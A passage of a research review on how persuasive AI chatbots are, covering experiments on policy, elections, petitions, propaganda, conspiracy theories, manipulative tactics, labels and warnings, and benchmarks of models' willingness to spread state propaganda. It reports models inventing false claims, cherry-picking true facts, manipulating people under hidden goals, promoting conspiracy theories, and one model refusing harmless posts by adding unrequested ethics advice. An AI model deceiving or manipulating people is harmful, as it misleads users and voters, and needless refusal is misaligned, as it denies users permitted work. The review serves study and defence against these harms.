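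The two teams reached different results on whether conversation makes a model more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a model was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Hackenburg and colleagues' study was larger and could detect smaller differences, so its result probably deserves more weight. That result also means that experiments in which people only read a message may underestimate how persuasive a chatbot can be.

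Greater persuasiveness sometimes came with a large loss of accuracy. The researchers rated 466,769 claims with the help of a model that could search the web, and found 81% of them accurate overall. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information reduced the share of accurate claims to 62%, from 78% with other instructions. When the researchers combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points. In those conversations the AI made an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, or about seven inaccurate claims per conversation. Across all conditions the average was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one per conversation.

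The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The trade-off between accuracy and persuasion may also be avoidable, since training on persuasive transcripts raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points with no loss of persuasion.

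A false claim can do harm without being more persuasive than a true one. In the 2026 contest, true and false claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants also seemed unable to tell them apart, as their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of false claims. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

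### Candidates and campaign videos

Candidates in a real election are a harder test than policy proposals, because many voters have already made up their minds. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before national elections in three countries. The American sample had 2,306 people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Each participant chose an issue or personal quality that mattered to them, then had a three-round conversation with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

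AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Effects were much larger among the 1,530 Canadian and 2,118 Polish participants, with shifts of up to 10 points, but it is not clear why.

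Talking to the pro-Harris chatbot also raised the share of people who said they would vote for her by 2.1 percentage points, and talking to the pro-Trump chatbot raised the share who said they would vote for him by 1.4 points.

In Canada, the chatbot supporting the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised his share by 7.2 points. The gap between people who talked to his chatbot and people who talked to his opponent's was larger, at 9.8 points, because it also includes any votes the opponent's chatbot took from him. The national experiments had no neutral chat for comparison, so readers have to check which kind of figure a report quotes.

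The chatbot arguing for Poilievre gained him only 2.5 points when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, which supports the idea that information matters. But the same instruction made no significant difference to vote choice for his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland.

The American chatbots' pro-Trump messages also scored 22.5 points lower than their pro-Harris ones on a 100-point accuracy scale. Lin and colleagues found the same imbalance when they had 12 other models write opening replies, and a panel with similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans broadly agreed with the accuracy ratings. Two political scientists quoted in Nature Asia (2025) conclude that AI persuasion can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when the models are told to be truthful.

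AEI puts the effect on likely Trump voters at about four times that of political advertisements in earlier elections. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object to such comparisons because the advertising figures come from different people in different settings, so they tested chatbots and a campaign video in the same experiment.

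The issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state tuition at American state colleges. Conversations with four chatbots added an average of 20.3 supporters per hundred people, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. AI therefore added 6.8 more than the video.

A second comparison, on the minimum wage, went wrong because the video appeared as a blank page. The researchers instead used an estimate of 9.7 points for a similar video from an earlier experiment, which fell to 5.9 when they reweighted it to match the new participants. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, so their lead was 3.9 points without the reweighting and 7.7 with it. The immigration result is much better evidence. Even there, the chatbots took more of people's time than the video did, using a median of 614 words to make their case, and a campaign might be able to show someone several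 videos in the time one conversation takes.

The experiments also give mixed evidence for the claim-density account. Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt as the 2025 study but found no overall benefit. The prompt seemed to help Claude and Grok, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points with a plain prompt to 11.0 with the information prompt. In an analysis of 4,790 conversations, citing sources and numbers had almost no association with persuasion, while urging people to take a concrete action had a strong one. This analysis is correlational, and it used ratings of how prominently a chatbot cited evidence, not counts of its claims. Still, the best prompt probably varies by model. All the AI persuaders in the first three experiments of the 2026 contest had the information prompt, so if GPT-5.4 responds to it as GPT-5 did, the contest may understate how persuasive AI could be.

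### From opinions to actions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to a model leads people to act on a political issue, since people can change their minds about a policy and do nothing about it. It gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants first talked to a model for about seven minutes, either about the petition or about something neutral. A signature counted only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

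The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Participants also gave the organisation an average of 8p more from a bonus payment. These effects are at least comparable with those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages in earlier experiments, though the methods and settings varied widely.

The models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Arguing from information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the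 strategies had the largest effect on signatures, at 23.7 points.

These correlations are imprecise because they come from only a few averages. The strategies also differed much less in their effect on signing than on opinions, which leaves little variation to correlate. But a plausible reason for the divergence is that information may help to convince opponents, whereas supporters may only need a prompt to act. In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

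A campaign can therefore gain from AI without changing anyone's mind, and a test that measures only opinions would miss that gain. Such a test could also rank models in the wrong order if the main concern is what people do.

The last experiment in the 2026 contest included human persuaders, unlike the petition experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6p per person and the AI raised an extra 21.3p.

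The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who did gave more. The researchers had told it to explain what an individual donation achieves, not just to give information about the cause, so its success does not contradict the petition results. The marginal effect was 14.7p per person, although people may give away a bonus they have just received more readily than their own money. Canvassers may also be less practised at persuading people by text than in person.

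### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. AI's lead over human persuaders had shrunk from 5.6 points (12.9 against 7.3) to 1.5 points (1.9 against 0.4), with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4. About two-thirds of the participants responded, and those who had talked to an AI were as likely to respond as those who had talked to a person. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, so its results deserve a little more caution than the main ones.

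AI's effect fell to 14% of its original size. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o's effect was still 36–42% of its original size after one month, which suggests that much of the effect fades within months, though the two studies used different models and issues. AI's effects did not fade faster than those of human persuaders. The researchers had thought they might, since participants had little time to question AI's long, rapid messages. The remaining effect also makes it less likely that participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

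How much durability matters depends on the harm. If the conversation takes place the day before an election, the immediate effect is the relevant one. A signature or donation also counts even if the person later loses interest. For a lasting change in public opinion, 1.9 points is a better guide than 12.9, unless people have such conversations repeatedly. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether each conversation would only restore what had faded.

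In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave this second time, but the charity would still have had the original donations.

### Paid volunteers and strangers

All of these experiments used people who had agreed to take part in a study. Participants in the 2026 contest earned about £12 an hour, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a test of engagement. AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups the researchers examined, but every subgroup consisted of volunteers. People who would ignore a political message might respond differently from these volunteers if a chatbot did engage them.

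In the 2025 study, participants could leave after two turns and still receive their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven, so payment does not fully explain their attention. However, they had already set aside time for a survey, unlike people who receive an unexpected text message. Experiments that require participants to start a conversation also cannot show how many people would choose to start one.

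It is also unclear how people would react to a chatbot if they knew its purpose. Participants in the 2026 contest did not know whether their partner was an AI. According to Nature Asia, participants in the experiments on voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the supplement by Lin and colleagues, the researchers in the American experiment told people beforehand that the AI was neutral and revealed its instructions only afterwards. A chatbot that openly works for a candidate might be less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to correct misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased.

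The human persuaders were at some disadvantage as well. They could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply, as campaign staff could, and this probably widened the gap in speed that seems to account for much of AI's lead. They were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A friend or a family doctor may be more persuasive than a champion debater or a chatbot, but none of these experiments made that comparison. The experiments didn't test speech either, where an AI can't deliver 294 words in a second.

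Finally, each participant in the 2026 contest heard from only one persuader in a conversation. In an election, rival campaigns often compete for the same voters, and someone may talk to one side's chatbot one day and the other side's the next.

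## Experiments with propaganda, false claims and manipulative tactics

A chatbot can persuade someone to support a housing policy without deceiving them, so the experiments on policies and candidates are only indirect evidence about disinformation. Other researchers have studied disinformation more directly by testing propaganda, conspiracy theories and chatbots instructed to manipulate people.

### GPT-3 against real propaganda

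One of the first of these experiments took place in December 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared articles by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with propaganda that journalists and researchers had traced to covert Russian or Iranian campaigns.

The real articles covered six topics. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall, and another that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects to imitate, and had it write three new articles. They then asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the main points. Each person rated four of the points without reading anything, as a control,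 and the other two after reading an article on each.

Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the main point, compared with 47.4% of those who read real propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's version therefore raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, 3.9 points less than the real propaganda did.

With a little human help, GPT-3's articles produced nearly as much agreement as real propaganda. Two of the 18 articles had failed to make the intended point, and leaving them out raised agreement to 45.6%. Rewriting the prompts in fluent English raised it to 46.4%. Neither figure differed significantly from that for real propaganda. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-3's effect as 21.2 percentage points, which matches the result without the two failed articles.

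When the researchers improved the prompts and also picked the best of GPT-3's three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the real propaganda. This figure probably overstates how persuasive GPT-3 was. The researchers picked the best articles using results from the same survey, so some will have scored highest by chance, and there was only one real propaganda article per topic to choose from.

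Real propaganda is a good baseline because it is what propagandists published without a model's help. If the researchers had written the human articles themselves, they might have done much better or much worse than a real operation, and nobody could have told which. The real articles contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy, so a model could replace them without writing brilliantly.

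Investigators had caught all six articles in the baseline, and the ones they miss may be better propaganda. Some of the claims were debatable rather than false, so people who agreed with them were not always deceived. The experiment also left out cost, and Goldstein and colleagues point out that a propagandist could spend any savings on fake accounts and websites.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

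A chatbot can answer a reader's doubts, which an article can't. If the truth has better evidence, a chatbot that defends it might have an advantage over one that promotes falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, so that everyone's belief could rise or fall substantially. They then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

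The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. This model raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when promoting it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when debunking it. The second experiment used the ordinary commercial GPT-4o, which raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The average effects of promoting and debunking did not differ in size by a statistically significant amount in either experiment.

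Debunking produced large changes of mind more often than promotion did. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while promotion moved only 7% that far.

Removing the safeguards made little difference, because the commercial version of GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily. It argued for them in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to. Someone with access to the commercial version would have gained almost nothing from a modified one for this misuse.

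### Accuracy instructions and refusals

In the first two experiments, the prompt permitted the model to invent evidence. In the third, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking remained about as effective as before, at 11.0 points, but the effect of promotion fell to 4.6 points.

The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not try, and often ended up arguing against the theory while presenting the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory, but its effect was only 64% as large as without the instruction.

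The share of false claims in the model's case for the theories had dropped from 22.8% to 5.9%, yet belief still rose because the model could cherry-pick true facts. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. Fact-checkers may miss it because they usually assess claims one at a time, and each claim may be accurate.

A propagandist who writes the prompt would leave out the accuracy instruction. The instruction is more useful for showing what developers could build into their models, and the fourth experiment suggests that one developer had done something similar. Costello and colleagues tested four newer models with their normal safeguards and again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the researchers told each model to promote a theory.

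| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | False claims among its supporting claims | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations and openly declined in another 15.6%. Participants believed the theory less afterward, although the researchers had told the model to make them believe it more. The other three models were persuasive, but more lying was not associated with more persuasion. Of the three, Claude had the largest effect and the smallest share of false claims.

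GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that a capable model can resist this kind of misuse, but a propagandist could still use one of the other three models.

None of the four experiments compared the chatbots with another source of the same falsehoods, such as a conspiracy website or a persuasive friend. The increases of 12 to 23 points are therefore absolute effects, not marginal ones. The experiments also had no neutral chat for comparison, because earlier studies with this design had found that neutral chats barely changed beliefs. All participants were undecided at the start, and committed believers and firm sceptics may be harder to sway.

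### Corrections and sharing

Costello and colleagues could not ethically leave participants with a stronger belief in a false theory, so they corrected the falsehoods at the end. Participants who had talked to a chatbot promoting such a theory read that the chatbot might have used false information. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the transcript of their first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim.

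In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment was initially 49% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. This rose to 99% after a conversation with the chatbot promoting the claim, then fell to 10% after the correction.

This is good evidence that the new beliefs were not fixed, but the conditions for correcting them were close to ideal. The correction came within minutes, from a source that could address exactly what the participant had heard, and the participant had to sit through it to finish the study. A fact-checker who publishes an article a week later has none of these advantages.

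In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points. After promotion, the share willing to post in favour rose by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

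Private belief had moved about as far in both directions, so the difference must have another cause. People may be more careful with their reputation than with their opinions, and hesitate to post something that could turn out to be false. If so, a disinformation campaign that relies on converts to spread its message would do worse than its effect on belief suggests. The posts were hypothetical, however, because the researchers did not want to add conspiracy theories to real social media.

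### DeepMind's nine experiments

Unlike Costello and colleagues, Akbulut and colleagues deliberately varied whether the chatbot used manipulative tactics. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, testing Google's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, personal finance and health.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal, such as ending federal funding for American public broadcasters. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a stable fund and a riskier one. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects.

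The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- Under explicit steering, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to prefer the riskier fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics to achieve it.
- Under non-explicit steering, the chatbot had the same kind of hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told it not to invent information or deceive the participant.
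- In the control condition, participants turned over information cards instead of talking to a chatbot. The cards also favoured one side.

Participants gave their view again after at least five exchanges with the chatbot, or after reading the cards. The researchers counted people as having switched if they had started on the other side and crossed the midpoint. They counted people as having strengthened their view if they had started neutral or on the favoured side and moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale.

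Participants then had two chances to act. The first was free, and let them sign a petition or ask to see a financial or health adviser. The second involved bonus money, which they could donate in part to a campaign group, stake on their investment choice, or give up in part for a trial of the supplement. Participants learned afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

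These percentages come from the study's counts and combine the three countries.

| Domain and outcome | Information cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal only | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
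| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. The odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. In finance, 327 people switched sides after talking to the manipulative chatbot and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. Dividing 1.87 by 0.54 gives an odds ratio of 3.4. The share of people who switched was less than twice as high with the chatbot (65%) as with the cards (35%). The odds ratios were 2.1 for policy and 1.4 for health.

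The chatbots changed people's actions less than their beliefs. In policy, both chatbots produced more signatures than the cards, but the difference in donations could have been due to chance. In finance, they led more people to stake their bonus, but not more to ask for an adviser. In health, neither chatbot had a detectable effect on either action. The chatbot with only a hidden goal strengthened people's views less than the cards did.

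### Differences between domains and countries

The manipulative chatbot was, if anything, more successful in health than in finance, strengthening the views of 59% of people in health and 49% in finance. Its advantage was larger in finance because the cards worked on only 17% of people there, compared with 58% in health. The odds ratios alone therefore make AI look far more manipulative about money than about health.

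The researchers suggest that the wording of the cards may explain this. The health cards read like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, while the finance cards read like analysts' opinions. The choice of baseline therefore accounts for part of the difference between domains. The chatbot was also weaker in health, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable, possibly because Google's safeguards on medical topics restricted it.

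Still, the cards are a better comparison than no information would be. They were also one-sided, so the difference between their effect and the chatbots' effect shows roughly how much conversation adds to biased information that people could have read for themselves.

Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in five of twelve. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to take the actions on offer, with or without money, even though fewer of them strengthened their views.

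However, these comparisons combine the chatbot conditions with the cards, so they show that people in India acted more often overall, but not whether the chatbot had a larger effect on them. The policies and bonuses also differed between countries. The results are a good reason not to apply British or American findings to India, but they don't establish where AI manipulation works best.

### Why counting tactics does not predict success

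To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, vilifying other groups, sowing doubt about people's surroundings, sowing doubt about their perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the one with only a hidden goal.

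The first chatbot therefore used manipulative tactics more than three times as often, but it was hardly more successful. It got 49% of its opponents to switch sides, compared with 46% for the other chatbot, and the two had almost identical results for petitions and donations. None of these differences in results was statistically significant. Both chatbots could make ordinary arguments, and those arguments may explain most of their success.

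Some tactics may also backfire. Participants were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position when it had appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so when it had vilified others or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. A chatbot might also appeal to fear because the person is already resisting.

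Propensity and efficacy were sometimes related. In health, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of people who switched sides from 41% to 55%, and in finance it raised the share whose views grew stronger. The team did not count tactics in those two domains, so it is unclear which tactics caused these changes.

A safety test that only counts tactics would have rated the manipulative chatbot several times worse than the other chatbot on policy topics, although the two changed about the same number of minds. It could also pass a model that misleads people by cherry-picking facts, which is not among the eight tactics. Counting tactics is still useful for measuring process harm, but developers have to measure the effects on people to learn about outcomes.

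The count itself is also uncertain, because the language model that did the counting agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of difficult ones. When the team replaced the participants with simulated users, it found manipulative tactics in 64.5% and 22.3% of replies, more than double the rates with real people.

### Disclosing intent and labelling authorship

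Participants in these experiments had few of the defences people have in everyday life. In the DeepMind policy experiments, they could not leave the browser window to check whether the campaign group existed. Several teams have therefore tested whether a label or warning would protect people.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about a policy. They ran the experiment in late July 2026, days before an EU rule took effect that requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which was instructed to hide its aim of persuading them. A third saw no label, a third saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for.

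People moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position without a label and 13.1 points with the AI label, so the label made no meaningful difference. They moved only 6.3 points when they could see the instructions.

Nearly 98% of those who saw the label remembered it, so the difference can't be due to people missing it. The label gave them little new information, because even without it 98–99% of participants knew they were talking to an AI. But they did not know that someone had told the AI to persuade them of a particular view. Those who learned this silently argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

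Readers' prior knowledge that an AI wrote a message probably doesn't fully explain why labeling it makes little difference to its persuasiveness. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read a short AI-written message about a policy. Only 31% of those who saw no label guessed that an AI had written it, so a label would have given most people new information. Yet the messages were about equally persuasive whether the researchers attributed them to an AI, attributed them to a human expert or named no author.

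A more basic reason may be that authorship has little to do with whether an argument is sound. If a message gives good reasons for importing cheaper medicines, those reasons are as good from a machine as from a person. The persuader's purpose matters more, because someone told to argue for one side will probably leave out facts that favour the other. The messages in the American experiment were also cleared of factual errors and labelled as coming from an "expert" AI, so readers had even less reason to doubt them.

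Images are different because a photograph persuades people by seeming to record something that happened, and learning that an AI made it removes much of that evidence. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) found that every label tested made people less likely to believe misleading AI-generated images. In the first experiment, a label saying "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and one describing the image as manipulated lowered it by 0.27. But the "AI-generated" label had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share the image.

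### Warnings when the persuader won't disclose

The disclosure that worked for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr depends on the persuader being honest. A company that runs a campaign's chatbot may comply with a law requiring disclosure, but a covert influence operation won't publish its chatbot's instructions. But a platform or a school can give a general warning without knowing what any particular chatbot has been instructed to do.

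In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested warnings about AI persuasion in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side of an issue. Across both experiments, warnings cut the change in people's views by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no significant additional benefit.

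The protection was modest in absolute terms, at 1.8 points in the first experiment and about three in the second. In the second experiment, the general warning alone narrowly missed statistical significance. The topics were political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and Orchinik and Rand caution that a warning may work differently for factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories, which are closer to disinformation. A warning might also make people resist a chatbot that is correcting a false belief.

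These two experiments also did not include human persuaders, so they show how much of a chatbot's effect a warning can remove, but not whether it would narrow AI's lead over people. Someone who learns that a canvasser is working from a script may become as wary as someone warned about a chatbot, in which case warnings would reduce AI and human persuasion alike.

Other evidence suggests that people can accept a warning and still be influenced. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed participants a deepfake, a realistic fake video, of an invented official admitting to a bribe. Participants rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average rating was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 when participants read beforehand that the video was a deepfake. It was −0.29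 among participants who saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise, so more than a third of the deepfake's effect remained despite the warning.

The video influenced even people who said they believed the warning. Participants may have treated the confession as part of a story, since the official and the bribe were fictional. But *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, which reports a later pair of experiments, also found that a specific warning only partly reduced a deepfake's influence. Undermining the credibility of the witness in the video did not make the warning more effective.

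Warnings may do even less to counter an ordinary assistant that flatters its users. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less, but did not detectably change how sure they were that they were right or how willing they were to make amends. The chatbot still left them feeling understood, which may be why flattery works even on people who recognize it.

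Warnings can also do harm. In one of the deepfake experiments, a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the average guilt rating for a genuine video from 2.18 to 1.49. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that readers doubted labelled headlines even when they were true or written by a person, because readers assumed that an AI had produced the whole story. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, cites evidence that labels can also make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label, which could benefit influence operations that evade the labelling system.

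Training people in advance to recognise manipulation, known as prebunking, may avoid some of these side effects. According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), an analysis of 33 experiments found that prebunking helps people tell reliable information from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. But in five other studies, people who had learned to spot emotional manipulation were no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used posts and articles, so it is unclear how well the training would work in a conversation where a chatbot mixes manipulation with useful help.

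## Automated tests and simulated campaigns

Experiments with thousands of participants are slow and expensive, and researchers can't ethically have a model try to talk people into terrorism. So developers and outside researchers also test models without human subjects. They check whether a model will write propaganda on request, have it try to persuade another model, or simulate an entire influence operation.

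### Tests of willingness

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models from eight providers would help spread claims from real influence operations. The researchers' monitoring system collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. A language model extracts claims and scores each for the harm it would do if it were false and many citizens believed it, and another model fact-checks them. Each week, the researchers take the claims with the highest harm scores, remove any rated true, and sample 50 of the rest. Because the claims keep changing, developers can't prepare a model for a fixed list.

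Each model receives four requests for every claim, ranging from a plain request for a social media post to an instruction to write as a news influencer or campaigner. None of the requests mentions propaganda or where the claim came from. A judge model classifies each response by whether it weakened the claim, repeated it or made it more harmful, for example by adding invented details. Compliance is the share of responses that repeated the claim or made it more harmful. The judge model's classifications matched those of human raters on 92% of the responses that both assessed.

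A model might refuse a request because the claim is harmful or because the model avoids all political posts. To tell these reasons apart, Quelle and colleagues also tested the models on 50 harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 accurate statements critical of the Chinese government. The table gives compliance rates for seven of the models.

| Model | State-backed claims | State-backed claims made more harmful | Harmless facts | Accurate criticism of China |
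|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 1.1% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% | 0.5% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 0.7% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 0.0% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.6% | 4.2% | 96% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.3% | 9.5% | 97% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7% | 62.2% | 96% | 98% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest compliance, partly because it was cautious in general. It also failed on 30% of the harmless facts because it added unrequested advice about journalism ethics. Two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, readily wrote about harmless facts but mostly did not write accurate criticism of China, which looks more like censorship than safety.

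Counting only refusals would also have been misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but in 35% of cases it removed most or all of what made the claim harmful. The Ministral models often added harmful content instead. In an earlier run, one added a line about turning deadly pathogens into weapons, which was not in the original claim.

The direct request produced the most compliance, so a propagandist would not have needed an elaborate cover story. Newer models were not always more cautious. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13% of requests, compared with about 3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

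These figures measure propensity, as Quelle and colleagues acknowledge. They did not measure the posts' effect on readers' opinions. State-backed sources had already published every claim, so a compliant model adds only new versions. More versions could still help an operation, particularly if it needs them in many languages, but all the tests were in English.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested models' willingness to persuade in conversation and on more extreme topics. Their Attempt to Persuade Eval, developed at the research organisation FAR.AI, has 600 topics ranging from harmless opinions to mass murder and human trafficking. The researchers tell a model to convince a user of a statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out strongly opposed, and also labels each of the model's messages as an attempt to persuade or not. The researchers deliberately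 ignore whether the simulated user gives way, because a message that fails with one simulated user might work on a vulnerable person.

GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 most harmful topics, but it refused all 100 times when the researchers directly asked it to help with the same acts. A safety test that used only direct requests would therefore have missed the problem. The result does not depend much on which models do the labelling or play the user. GPT-4o's attempt rate on these topics stayed between 56% and 74% with five evaluators and two simulated users.

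*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that later models moved in different directions. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on the most harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro tried about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 35% of the time. A single score for a model can therefore be misleading if users can change its settings.

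### When a refusal prevents harm

A propagandist who gets a refusal from Claude Haiku can try Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that complied with 78% of the requests in InfoOps Bench. The refusal then prevents only what the propagandist could have achieved with Claude beyond what they achieve with Gemma. If Gemma works equally well, the refusal prevents nothing, however reliable it is. In the earlier table of baselines, the new chatbot would have persuaded 300 people and its rival 290, so a refusal by the new chatbot would have reduced the number persuaded by only ten.

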